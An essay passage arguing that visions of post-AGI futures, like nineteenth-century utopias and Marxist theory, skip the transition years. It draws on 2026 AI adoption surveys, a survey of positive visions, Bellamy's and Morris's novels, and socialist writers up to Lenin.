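# The missing years between today and imagined post-AGI futures

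## End states, transition paths and what it means to leave one out

Researchers, company founders and novelists have written many descriptions of a good future with advanced artificial intelligence. Often they describe a world that has already settled, where disease is rare, nobody has to work, and some arrangement keeps the peace between those who control the machines and everyone else. They tend to pass over the years between now and then, when people lose jobs, companies and governments race one another, and legislatures rewrite the rules on work and property, or fail to. Nineteenth-century utopian novelists and socialists had the same habit.

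Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a lower bar, requiring only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The journalist George Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test is generally accepted.

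Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years.

An end state is the settled social order that a vision describes. A transition path is a sequence of events, each with actors and causes, that leads from the present to an end state. The middle years are the period after AI begins to change work and power and before any new order has settled. They can begin before AGI does, so whether they have started does not depend on the disputed question of whether Astra is AGI. They also may not end on schedule. Genewein and colleagues think that society may go through a series of transformations instead of one large step when AGI appears. If so, a writer who describes a settled order is making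 a strong assumption.

Four kinds of text deal with this stretch of time, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose somebody writes about a country in 2050 where AI does most of the paid work and every adult lives on a dividend from the firms that own the AI. In a vision, the writer argues that such a country would be good and explains why. In a worldbuild, the writer depicts the country concretely, with its schools, its laws and perhaps one person's ordinary day. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, drew about 150 worldbuilds with a contest in 2022, according to *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding*. In a forecast, the writer estimates how likely the dividend is and when it might come. In a plan, the writer tells particular people, such as a finance minister, what to do about it and in what order. Only a plan always has to include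 a path from the present to the future it describes. A philosopher who asks whether life without work would be worth living can reasonably leave out the tax legislation, but the omission becomes a problem when the philosopher or their readers treat the answer as guidance on what to do next year.

### Capability, deployment and social change

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) divides "the transition" into three events that can have different dates. The report is a review of existing forecasts, drafted largely by language models under the direction of researchers at the policy institute RAND. The first event is the arrival of a capability in some AI system, probably inside the company that built the system. The second is deployment, when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third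 is social transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states become large enough to measure.

The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories took up electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will follow electricity's timetable, partly because sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps further by helping with its own deployment. Their distinction between stages resolves one common disagreement, since an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

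The stages can occur far apart, as they did in 2026. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The AGI Society reported that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, so the strongest capability existed before customers could buy it. VentureBeat reported in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for 167 years.

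Deployment was well behind this, though how far behind depends on what is measured. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the figures it released on 22 October, charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), 40.7% of firms with 250 or more workers said yes, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September. These figures measure recent use and payment respectively, but neither measures how much work the AI does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week.

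Employers had reported very little social transformation. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 95.7% of firms surveyed by the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment over six months. The rest were split almost evenly between more jobs and fewer. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three, whereas employees expected a 0.5% rise. These answers predate the autumn's mathematical results, and firms reporting on their own headcount would not capture the effect of competitors that never hired anyone. They are still good evidence that a startling capability can coexist, at least for a while, with a labour market that looks much the same as before.

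The middle years consist of several processes that run at different speeds, and the order in which their effects will appear is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues want security measures timed to capabilities, since a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it, but think labour and education policy can wait for economic effects. A writer who has mass unemployment arrive first and prompt politicians to act has therefore chosen one of several possible orderings. Control over the strongest systems might instead change hands before unemployment has risen much.

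### What a survey of positive visions found

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, which Ben Norman posted on 2 June 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is the most direct treatment of the missing path. Norman sorts hopeful writing about the world after AGI into five rough clusters, which he regards as ingredients that people can combine.

In the cluster he calls Abundance Aligns Incentives, AI makes the world so rich that shares are no longer worth fighting over. AI agents make bargaining easy, and defence takes fewer resources than attack. In Liberal Pluralist futures, nobody may impose a utopia on anybody else, and the main protection is the right to leave any community. Writers in the Waypoint cluster hold that people know too little about value to settle anything permanently and should keep their options open while they think. William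 MacAskill's "viatopia", an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, belongs here. Under Cosmic Bargains, humanity makes a deal with far more powerful AI successors and accepts a limited part of the universe in return for survival. Supporters of AI-Enabled Preference Extrapolation want AI to work out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought longer, and then act on that.

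Norman's first observation about the whole collection is that positive visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". They describe a stable condition and skip the period in which AI is advancing, the institutions for managing it are unfinished, and who will hold power is unsettled. He thinks most of the bad outcomes lie in that period, and that the choices people make in it will determine which future they get.

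He is particularly worried about a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. This is awkward for the abundance cluster, because the prospect of abundance could make the transition more violent even if abundance itself would keep the peace afterwards. Once everyone is rich, a slightly larger share may not be worth a war. But if people expect shares to freeze once growth takes off, they have a reason to grab as much as they can beforehand.

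The visions Norman collected contain a good deal of the transition path in their assumptions. The abundance cluster assumes that no single actor gains a decisive advantage before the mechanisms for cooperation are in place, which is a large claim about the middle years. Waypoint futures require that people can safely use AI for moral philosophy and forecasting during the transition. The cosmic bargain depends on human leverage, and one source Norman lists is present control over AI development, which humans may hold only for a time. Someone has to bring about each of these conditions, and the visions begin after that has happened.

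Norman also separates visions that specify a destination, such as cosmic bargains, from those that specify what he calls a generator, a process that should yield good outcomes whatever they turn out to be. A generator still leaves out the path from today to the point where that process can operate. In liberal pluralism, which is a generator, free movement between communities may produce good societies once courts or treaties protect it. But somebody must first set up those protections and make powerful actors obey them, and Norman finds the cluster vague on this point.

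Norman labels his observations as personal takes and did not score a sample of texts, so his "tend to" is not based on a count. He says his material comes almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, rationalist writing and analytic philosophy. He also focused on the broad structure of each vision and mostly excluded concrete worldbuilding. This probably skews the finding, because a dated history is more likely to appear in a worldbuild than in an argument about exit rights.

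Other people close to the subject have made similar complaints. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped convene a workshop on civilisation after AGI in July 2025, said afterwards that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. In the online discussion around *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, the best plan amounts to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Norman and Forethought, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, object that when leaders of AI companies list cured diseases and general prosperity, they leave the larger questions open. These people read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it does make it unlikely that Norman overlooked a well-known body of transition plans in his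 own field.

### Degrees of omission, and four questions

A writer can leave out all or only part of the transition path. The country with the dividend, which is entirely invented, is again the example.

A story that opens in 2050 with a monthly payment arriving in everyone's account has an end state but no transition path. A more careful writer adds dates: AI does most office work by 2032, parliament passes a Dividend Act in 2035, and the first full payment goes out in 2041. This list of events resembles a history, but it doesn't explain why parliament passed the act.

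In a causal chain, each event gives somebody a reason to bring about the next. Suppose office workers lose their jobs in the suburbs that decide elections. The governing party loses two by-elections there, and its leader, with eighteen months to go before a general election, proposes a tax on AI firms to pay for a dividend. The firms accept because the opposition has promised to nationalise them. A reader can then question whether the firms would believe the threat, or whether laid-off office workers would vote for a dividend or for a ban on the software that replaced them.

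A chain of events with failure branches also covers what happens if a step fails. For example, the firms might move their data centres abroad before the tax begins, so that it raises only half of what the treasury expected. The government would then have to choose between paying a dividend too small to cover the rent and negotiating a common tax rate with neighbouring countries, two of which would profit from refusing.

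Failure branches matter more than their place at the end of the list suggests. If a path has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole path succeeds about one time in three. A writer who describes only the success leaves out the failures, which together are about twice as likely. A detailed causal chain can still be wrong at every step, but the detail lets readers point out which steps are wrong.

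A reader can see what a given story contains by asking who acts, what reason they have to act at that moment, what happens to those who lose, and what happens if the step fails.

With the first question, a reader can find sentences that name no specific actor, such as "society adapts" or "institutions emerge". In the invented country, a party leader proposes the tax, so a reader can ask whether any party leader would propose it.

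The words "at that moment" matter most in the second. People in an end state often have excellent reasons to keep it going, but the people who must build it do not have those reasons yet. Under the abundance cluster, Norman lists the assumption that actors must find the promise of enormous wealth credible enough to change what they do now. A general who doubts that promise still has an ordinary reason to seize an advantage.

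The losers may be laid-off clerks, owners facing a new tax, or whole countries that started late. They are usually still there when the writer stops mentioning them, and some can block the next step. Norman makes the related point that bargaining may be efficient without being fair, and that if the powerful use a head start to lock in their position, growth for everyone does not help those who began behind.

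One of the surveyed visions partly answers the question about failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a process called coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI looks for what humanity's wishes would agree on after reflection. If it finds no agreement, the process should halt visibly rather than force a result, and a "Last Judge" could veto the outcome. Few visions include safeguards this definite. But these cover only failures that occur once the process is running, and they help only if they were built correctly and somebody detects the failure in time. That leaves open who would build them in the middle years, and why their rivals would wait in the meantime.

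## Utopias entered by sleep, voyage or a jump in time

Long before anyone wrote about AGI, novelists had a standard way to introduce readers to a settled society. A traveller lands on an unknown island, or someone falls asleep and wakes a century or more later, and a friendly resident explains the laws. A jump forward in time is called a time skip. A philosopher can leave out the sleeper and assume that everything went well, as Nick Bostrom does in *Deep Utopia* (2024).

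Thomas More, who coined the word "utopia" in 1516, set his on an island that was once part of the continent. In the translation at Luminarium, an online anthology of English literature, a conqueror named Utopus easily subdued the inhabitants, reformed their government and ordered a channel fifteen miles long to cut them off from the mainland. He made his own soldiers dig too, so that the inhabitants would not think he was treating them as slaves. More covers the conquest in about a sentence, and it would not show English readers, who had no Utopus, how to create such a society. But he hardly needed a better explanation, because his Utopia exists at the same time as England and doesn't depend on anything the English do.

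Louis-Sébastien Mercier moved utopia from a distant place to a future time in *L'An 2440* (1771). His narrator falls asleep in eighteenth-century Paris and wakes in the year 2440, when France has a rational government on Enlightenment lines, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Mercier, Louis-Sébastien*. The missing years become a problem only when a writer sets utopia in the reader's own society at a later date, because something must have happened in between to bring it about.

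Mercier's readers do not seem to have minded the missing years. *Utopia, reform and revolution* (2001) cites the historian Robert Darnton's finding that no clandestine work of the late eighteenth century sold more widely than his book. The book later fell out of favor suddenly and completely, which the article attributes partly to the French Revolution's achievements. Perhaps a dream of Paris in 2440 was less interesting once Parisians were changing the government themselves. Mercier took part in the Revolution and went to prison during the Terror.

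### Bellamy's merger without opponents

Edward Bellamy, an American journalist and novelist, published *Looking Backward* in 1888. Its narrator, Julian West, is a rich Bostonian with insomnia who has built a soundproof vault under his house. On the worst nights he pays a mesmerist to put him to sleep there. On 30 May 1887 he reads that another strike will delay work on the house he needs before he can marry. He goes home furious with the strikers and sends for the mesmerist. The house burns down above him, nobody knows to look for him, and a physician named Dr Leete revives him on 10 September 2000.

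In Bellamy's *Looking Backward, 2000 to 1887*, West asks what became of the labour question. Leete replies that industrial evolution largely settled it, leaving society little to do, and he spends much of an evening explaining how.

While firms were small, each worker mattered to his employer, and a worker with a little capital could become an employer himself. Then steam and the telegraph gave large companies an advantage. A single worker was powerless against a corporation, so workers formed unions and went on strike. The public also hated the corporations but could not stop them, because they produced far more with the same labour. Railways merged until a few syndicates controlled every line. City stores took over their rivals and hired the former shopkeepers as clerks. Investors who had lost their businesses put their money into the corporations that had displaced them.

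Eventually people saw that this process only had to continue. If a few trusts were more efficient than many firms, one trust would be more efficient still. So early in the twentieth century the nation combined all its capital in a single syndicate, which Leete calls the Great Trust, and ran it for everyone's profit. Every citizen worked for it from age twenty-one to forty-five, on the model of military service.

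West supposes that such a change must have caused great bloodshed. Leete tells him that there was "absolutely no violence". People had long seen the change coming, and they had learned from the corporations that one management could direct hundreds of thousands of workers. By then the public had stopped resenting the corporations and saw them as a necessary stage.

In Leete's account, each stage creates the conditions for the next, so readers can argue with it. They might doubt that efficiency keeps rising with size, or that a government would let the trusts go on growing. Leete thinks breaking them up would have meant going back to the days of stagecoaches. But Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, two years after the novel appeared, and the Supreme Court used it to break up Standard Oil in 1911.

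Even if Leete is right about efficiency, his mechanism could only produce a single enormous private company. Economies of scale give nobody a reason to hand that company to the public, so somebody has to take it from the shareholders. Much later in the book, Leete says a "national party" did so, having won over a majority from all classes after the labour parties had proved too narrow. He spends one paragraph on this, and he gives no election date, names no leader, and does not explain on what terms the owners gave up the mills and railways.

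The owners are almost absent from Dr. Leete's history. He says that opposing the change by force was as hopeless as opposing it by argument. The richest people in America must therefore either have agreed or have found nobody willing to fight for them. Bellamy could imagine a different reaction, however. Near the end, West dreams that he is back in 1887, at dinner with his fiancée's family and their wealthy friends. When he tries to explain the new system, they call him a madman and a fanatic, and her father orders the other men to put him out.

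Several of Leete's other answers depend on conditions that exist only after the change. West objects that the politicians of his day were too corrupt to run the nation's industries. Leete agrees, and adds that an official in 2000 has no way to profit from misusing power. But the first officials of the Great Trust had grown up under the old system, and they took over every factory in the country before the new incentives could take effect. Pay raises the same difficulty. West and Leete agree that a government that set everybody's wages in 1887 would have fallen before the second pay day, but neither asks how the Great Trust got through its own first pay day.

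Bellamy defended the speed of the change after a reviewer in the *Boston Transcript* suggested that he should have allowed seventy-five centuries for it instead of about fifty years. In a reply that he added to the book as a postscript, he insisted that the story was a serious forecast and listed great changes that had come quickly. The British took Quebec in 1759, and thirty years later the Americans had their own president. Italy was united under a king fifteen years after the defeat at Novara, and Germany unified in seven years. American abolitionists founded a society in 1832 and dissolved it in 1870, after slavery had ended.

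Bellamy admitted that these cases did not prove his own revolution was coming, only that change can be fast once conditions are ripe. They do support that, but all four involved wars, while the revolution he imagined happens without fighting. The last case involved the American Civil War, and West falls asleep on Decoration Day, the holiday for that war's Union dead, after visiting the grave of his fiancée's brother.

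A preacher in Bellamy's year 2000 praises "the most bloodless of revolutions", yet wishes he could exchange his comfortable life for a place among the heroes of "that stormy epoch of transition". It is hard to see why the transition needed heroes if nobody resisted. Leete also tells West that the great monopolies had paid the anarchists of the 1880s to discredit reform. West adds a footnote saying this theory is completely wrong, however obvious it may look in retrospect. Bellamy evidently knew that people living in an end state might tidy up the history of how they got there.

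### What the novel's readers did next

None of these gaps hurt the book's appeal. Sales grew from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands and finally millions of copies, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Looking Backward at 2000*. Bellamy, as quoted by Bunk, said he had begun with "a cloud-palace for an ideal humanity" and realised while writing that it pointed to a definite scheme for reorganising industry. Readers founded numerous Nationalist Clubs to promote the scheme, according to the *Edward Bellamy* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, and the name referred to nationalising industry.

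The clubs lasted only a few years, and by the mid-1890s little was left of the movement. Many members moved into the People's Party, which campaigned in 1892 for public ownership of the railways and telegraphs. So a writer can leave out the path and still get people to act. Leaving it out may even help, since people find it easy to join a cause when the outcome looks inevitable and painless. But the club members then had to work out the steps that Leete had skipped. They ended up demanding public ownership of railways and telegraphs, which was much less than the Great Trust and which a party could put to voters. Political movements fade for many reasons, so the clubs' short life is weak evidence that the missing path caused their decline.

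Bellamy himself came back to the subject. His sequel, *Equality* (1897), has a chapter on the transition period.

### Morris's answer: massacre, strike and civil war

William Morris, the English designer, poet and socialist, disliked the future Bellamy imagined. *William Morris and the Early Days of the Socialist Movement*, a memoir by one of his comrades, calls his *News from Nowhere* a "counterblast" to *Looking Backward*. Morris published it in instalments in the Socialist League's journal, *Commonweal*, from January to October 1890, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *News from Nowhere*.

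William Morris's *News from Nowhere* also uses a sleeper. A man goes home from a quarrelsome Socialist League meeting about what would follow the revolution, wishing he could see a single day of that future. He wakes in summer beside a clean Thames, near a stone bridge that opened in 2003, and meets a boatman who doesn't understand why anyone would pay him. When he asks an old man named Hammond whether the change came peacefully, Hammond says it was "war from beginning to end", a very different answer from the one Leete gives in *Looking Backward*.

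Hammond begins late in the nineteenth century, when some socialists said openly that full equality was the only reasonable aim but did not believe that exhausted workers could even imagine it. They settled for gradual legal reforms, hoping these would slowly make being rich not worth the trouble. When the law shortened the working day, employers could cancel out the gain by cutting pay, so Parliament set minimum wages. It then had to fix maximum prices for necessities, and later the government opened its own factories and markets. Employers resisted at every stage, and trade began to break down. Workers grew poorer, but they also learned to organise, and in time nearly all the trades belonged to one federation that could shut down a whole industry.

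The crisis came in 1952, one of the worst of many bad years. The government factories nearly collapsed, and much of the population had to live on charity. The federation, the Combined Workers, voted for a Resolution that would have led to it running the country's natural resources and machinery and reduced the owners to pensioners. Both sides took this as a declaration of war.

Morris has Hammond recall that police attacked a workers' meeting in Trafalgar Square, and five people died. A much larger crowd came back and drove the police off, and several more people died on each side. The next day London was in turmoil, and workers' leaders formed a Committee of Public Safety, which had no armed force and could do little except put up posters. The government then gave command of the capital to one of its cleverest generals. At first he took no visible action, so thoughtful people concluded that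 somebody was preparing a plot. Soon afterwards his soldiers fired on a crowd in the square. Hammond dates the civil war from that massacre, though hardly anyone realised at the time that the war had begun.

Once the first terror passed, people were more angry than afraid. The Committee resumed its meetings and became a rival to Parliament. The government appeared to give way on everything, and crowds celebrated in the parks, while the leaders of the two main parties planned a coup together. When they moved against the workers' leaders, they found that the movement did not depend on them. Morris describes a mass of sympathisers linked through many small centres, each with very simple instructions. The next morning there were no newspapers, and by noon everyone knew that a general strike had begun.

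Ministers wavered from hour to hour between giving in and ordering another massacre. They could not count on the army to carry it out because, Morris explains, the first had badly shaken the soldiers. The strike forced the government to concede. Armed upper-class bands calling themselves the Friends of Order then began an irregular war. The government eventually joined them with whatever troops it could gather, but their side lost.

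Morris gives his actors reasons to act at particular moments, which Bellamy almost never does. The Combined Workers vote for the Resolution when people are hungry and the official remedy has just failed. The losers resist by hiring a general, plotting, and finally taking up arms. Hammond also describes how the revolution might never have come. Without the workers' instinct for freedom, he thinks, the reforms would have lifted some workers to moderate comfort and left a large class below them in a more hopeless slavery than before.

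That instinct is also the story's weak point. Hammond calls it a longing like a lover's passion, and it tips events towards the workers whenever they could go either way. The failed reforms radicalise the workers, the massacre angers them and the coup sets off the strike. Any of these might have broken the movement instead, and a general whose troops were willing to fire a second time would probably have ended it.

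Morris was partly writing from experience. In 1887 the London police under Sir Charles Warren had broken up processions heading to a banned meeting in Trafalgar Square, and Morris wrote in *Commonweal* that Warren had attacked peaceful marchers the way bandits would. This helps explain why the street fighting is much more convincing than anything in Bellamy. It also means the class conflict he imagines in 1952 looks much like that of 1887.

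Bellamy called his romance a forecast, although he skipped the path to his utopia. Morris narrated the path in detail, but the memoir describes his story as a jeu d'esprit that he wrote largely on trains, and recalls that he was surprised and amused when people discussed it as a textbook of socialist politics.

### Robinson's complaint and Jameson's defence

A century later, the American novelist Kim Stanley Robinson made this problem part of the plot of *Pacific Edge* (1990). The novel is set in Orange County, California, in 2065, as Reactor's *Water, love, and meetings* (2010) notes. One of its characters is trying to write a utopia and decides that the genre is a cheat. He complains that authors since More have given their characters a clean break from the history that readers are stuck in. Robinson made the same complaint in an interview carried by Gizmodo, saying that utopian novels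 are "cut off from history" and "always somehow get a fresh start". In *Pacific Edge* he wanted to trace a historical path from the present to his utopia.

His remedy was partly to redefine utopia. In the novel it is a process with no end, summed up as "Struggle forever" in a passage collected in Goodreads' *Pacific Edge Quotes*. If the good society is itself a struggle, its characters cannot begin after the struggle is over. This definition leaves open how long the change would take. In the interview, Robinson guessed that remaking California might take five hundred years, whereas the novel allows seventy-five.

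The complaint applies exactly to More's *Utopia*, whose founder has a channel dug to cut the country off from the mainland. It applies less obviously to Bellamy, whose Boston has the same river and harbour as before and who did not regard its society as finished. Magid (2007) relates in *Notes on the Future* that when a young admirer asked whether the society in *Equality* was the end of human progress, Bellamy answered that it was "only the beginning". Bellamy's fresh start is political, since West wakes in a country with no parties, no wars and no former owners trying to reclaim their railways.

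The literary critic Fredric Jameson (2005) defended the break in *Archaeologies of the Future*. He accepted that utopian writers cannot turn it into a practical transition, and called this a formal flaw. But in a passage quoted in *A Desire, Formally Speaking*, he argued that utopia still expressed people's relation to a political future better than any current programme of action. Radicals had got as far as mass protests but had no conception of how a worldwide transformation would follow. He thought the flaw became a strength under those conditions, because it made readers concentrate on the break itself when they could hardly believe in one. A detailed transition would have had to use existing parties and institutions, and so might have led back to a slightly improved present.

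The strength of this defence depends on what readers already believe. Bellamy's imaginary historian recalls that people in 1887 expected their industrial system to last, with a little patching, to the end of time. From the story of a sleeper who woke in a different world, they could learn that society might change, and the clubs suggest that some of them acted on the idea. Morris's comrades in the League already believed in the revolution and argued about what would happen on the day after it. Many people who now write about AGI are in a similar position to Morris's comrades. They expect AI to overturn the economy within a decade or two, so a vision that begins after the break offers them much less than it offered Jameson's readers.

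## Socialist thought: the goal described, the way there left open

Morris gave his comrades a dated account of a civil war and a picture of life after it. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, whose theory many of those comrades had adopted, declined on principle to provide either. They explained at length why capitalism would break down, but gave only a few paragraphs to the classless society that would replace it. They wrote very little about the years between, when a workers' government would have to run factories, feed cities and deal with the former owners.

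### Why Marx wrote no recipes

Marx's best-known refusal to write plans for the future appears in the *Afterword to the Second German Edition* (1873) of *Capital*. A Paris journal that followed the philosopher Auguste Comte had reproached him for merely analysing existing facts in the book. Marx mocked the reviewer by pretending to be astonished that anyone expected him to write recipes "for the cook-shops of the future".

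In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), Engels praised the early socialists Charles Fourier, Robert Owen and Henri de Saint-Simon for their criticism of society, but thought they had lived too early to solve its problems. He argued that because industry had barely developed, they had to invent solutions, and that the more detail they added, the further they drifted into "pure phantasies". Their plans were very detailed. The political theorist David Leopold mentions in *On Marxian Utopophobia* that Fourier scheduled his citizens' work by the hour and that Owen laid down cooling-off periods for divorce. Engels believed that the means of ending class conflict must already exist in the present system of production, and that socialists had to discover them there.

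Marx's most direct statement about the transition path is in an 1881 letter to the Dutch socialist Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis, printed in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1881*. Dutch socialists wanted a congress in Zurich to discuss which laws a socialist government should pass first. Marx called this a mistake. He wrote that what to do at a given moment depends on the conditions at the time, and that no Frenchman before 1789 had any idea how the middle class would get what it was demanding. Speculation about a future programme, he thought, only distracted people from the present struggle. He also reassured Nieuwenhuis that socialists would not come to power anywhere until conditions let them frighten the bourgeoisie enough to gain time, and that once a real revolution broke out, the conditions for its next steps would also exist.

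One remark in the letter weakens his own argument. The Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city for two months in 1871, never seized the Bank of France. Marx thought that seizing it would have been enough to terrify the Commune's enemies at Versailles into giving way. A congress that discussed first measures might well have thought of the central bank beforehand. Marx and Engels had already included state control of credit among the ten measures in the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848.

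Leopold finds three arguments against blueprints in these and similar passages. A blueprint is undemocratic, because the people who will live in the new society should design it. It is impossible, because nobody can know the circumstances in advance. And it is unnecessary, because the new society is already growing inside the old one, so revolutionaries only have to deliver it, like midwives.

Leopold rejects all of these objections to planning. A written plan doesn't take away anyone's choices, just as a guidebook doesn't force a tourist to climb the Eiffel Tower. People find it helpful to plan the next fifteen years of their lives even though they know that deaths and job offers will upset the plan. Marx and Engels never identified anything in capitalism that would produce good institutions without somebody designing them, and Leopold thinks events since their deaths have made it less plausible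 that such institutions will emerge on their own.

The appeal to ignorance is more convincing for first measures than for the end state, since the right first measure may depend on who controls the railways at the time. But a party can prepare for several situations without predicting which one it will face. Marx was probably so relaxed about what he didn't know because of the midwife argument, since not knowing what the new institutions will be does little harm if workable ones are certain to emerge.

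### Two phases and a state in between

Marx came closest to describing the path in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on the draft programme of a new German workers' party. He distinguishes two phases of communist society. In the first, which has only just emerged from capitalism, workers own the means of production in common and receive certificates for the hours they work. Society first keeps back part of the product to replace machines, expand production, insure against disasters and pay for administration, schools, health services and people who cannot work. If someone works 40 hours and society keeps back 10 hours' worth, the worker gets a certificate for 30 hours and can exchange it for goods that took 30 hours to make.

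Marx knew this would leave people unequal. A worker with several children would be poorer than a single colleague with the same certificate, and a stronger worker could earn more. He thought these defects were inevitable at first. In the higher phase, when work has become something people want to do and goods are plentiful, society can give to each according to need.

Marx spends two sentences on how society would reach the first phase. He writes that a period of revolutionary transformation lies between capitalist and communist society, and that during it the state can only be "the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat", meaning rule by the class of wage workers. He doesn't explain how the class would choose its government, how long the period would last or what would make the rulers give up power. He then criticises the party because its programme does not deal with this period,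 but he doesn't deal with it either.

Marx and Engels did describe a path, however, and their theory of historical change was more serious than Bellamy's. In Engels's version, competition forces every manufacturer to improve his machines, which puts workers out of jobs and so destroys part of the market for what the machines make. The result is a crisis about once every ten years. Small firms fail, and large ones merge into joint-stock companies and then trusts. Engels's example is the English alkali industry, in which 48 works merged into one company in 1890. Salaried employees come to do everything the owners once did, and the state begins to take over the railways and telegraphs.

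Up to this point, Engels's account matches Dr Leete's. But Engels did not think a state takeover would end capitalism, since workers would still work for wages under a state that served the capitalists. In his view, the workers, by then the great majority, have to seize political power and turn the means of production into public property. Engels thus explained who would take the trusts from their shareholders, a question Bellamy avoided.

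Engels calls the taking of the means of production the state's "last independent act as a State". After that, he says, the state has no class left to hold down, so it has less and less to do and eventually dies out. Marx had praised some of the Commune's arrangements, such as delegates whom voters could recall and who earned workmen's wages, but neither he nor Engels built on these to explain how a workers' government would run an economy while its opponents were still trying to bring it down. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin objected in 1873 that workers who became rulers would stop being workers and would look down on everyone else from the heights of the state. To answer him, Marx needed to describe institutions that would prevent this.

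### Kautsky buys out the owners, and Bernstein drops the day after

In lectures in the Netherlands in 1902, Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy after Engels died, took up the question that Marx had dismissed. He was replying to a former minister who had argued that a workers' revolution was bound to fail. Half of his book *The Social Revolution* is about the day after the revolution, although Kautsky still denies that socialists should invent "recipes for the kitchens of the future" and warns that the revolution might take a decade of hard battles.

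In the chapter *The Expropriation of the Expropriators*, he asks what its interests and economic necessity would compel a workers' government to do, whatever its theories. He expects it to start by supporting the unemployed. Workers who could afford to refuse a job would no longer fear dismissal, and employers would have to give in to them until owning a factory brought more worry than profit. The owners would then ask the state to buy them out. The state would pay in bonds and recover the money through a progressive tax on the bondholders, slowly enough for a new generation to grow up under the new system before the tax took full effect.

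Kautsky sets out a causal chain that includes the losers, the owners. He gives them a reason to sell when they do, and he softens their loss by spreading it over years. The table of contents of the English edition, *The Social Revolution* (1903), lists further chapters on why people would keep working and how output could rise. Kautsky also saw that a new government could not let supplies of raw materials, tools and food be interrupted even briefly. But he skips a large step, how the workers win power. His thought experiment begins on a "fine day" when all power falls to them at one stroke, so the owners have already lost the contest for the state and are poorly placed to send their capital abroad or hire a general.

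Eduard Bernstein, who had been close to Engels, thought there might never be a day after the revolution. In 1898 he wrote that the final goal of socialism was nothing to him and the movement everything. He argued that capitalism was not collapsing as predicted and the middle classes were not disappearing. Workers were gaining votes, unions and cooperatives, and each gain was worth having in itself. Kautsky, who rejected this gradualist view, summarised it as the belief that democracy makes revolution unnecessary and that consumer cooperatives can slowly push capitalist firms out of one field after another.

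Bernstein's approach removes the risk of seizing a whole economy without knowing how to run it. If a cooperative fails, its members lose some money and other people learn from it. Rosa Luxemburg answered that choosing reform meant choosing a different goal, a milder capitalism, as well as a slower pace. Reform was certainly slow. Lenin later counted one million party members among Germany's 15 million wage-workers, after nearly half a century of what he considered unusually favourable legal conditions.

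### Lenin expects a simple machine

Lenin (1917) returned to Marx's two sentences in *The State and Revolution*, when the question of the transition had become urgent. He wrote the book in August and September 1917, while hiding from Russia's Provisional Government, and led the Bolsheviks to power that autumn. *The State Withers Away*, a Soviet text, credits him as the first to work out this question, so even loyal Marxists accepted that Marxism's founders had not done so.

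Lenin argued that workers would need a state to suppress the former owners, but only a very simple, temporary one. In his account, all earlier states had helped a minority hold down the majority, which took an elaborate apparatus and much bloodshed. Holding down a few exploiters would be "so easy, simple and natural" for the majority that armed workers could do it almost without special machinery. In the first phase of communism, they would also need a state to protect common property and distribute goods according to the work people did. Later, people would get used to following the basic rules of social life without being forced, and the state would wither away.

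Lenin would not specify when this would happen, and said that nobody knew how quickly or in what order. That was honest, but it doesn't tell the reader who decides that the time has come. In his account, habit brings the change about, and no official ever has to give up a post. He does not consider Bakunin's objection that the people running the transitional state might come to like it. A planned last chapter on the Russian revolutions of 1905 and 1917 never appeared, and Lenin explained in a postscript that it was more pleasant to go through a revolution than to write about one.

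By 1920 the simple machine had a political police force and an army of about five million.

### War communism, and what the war does not explain

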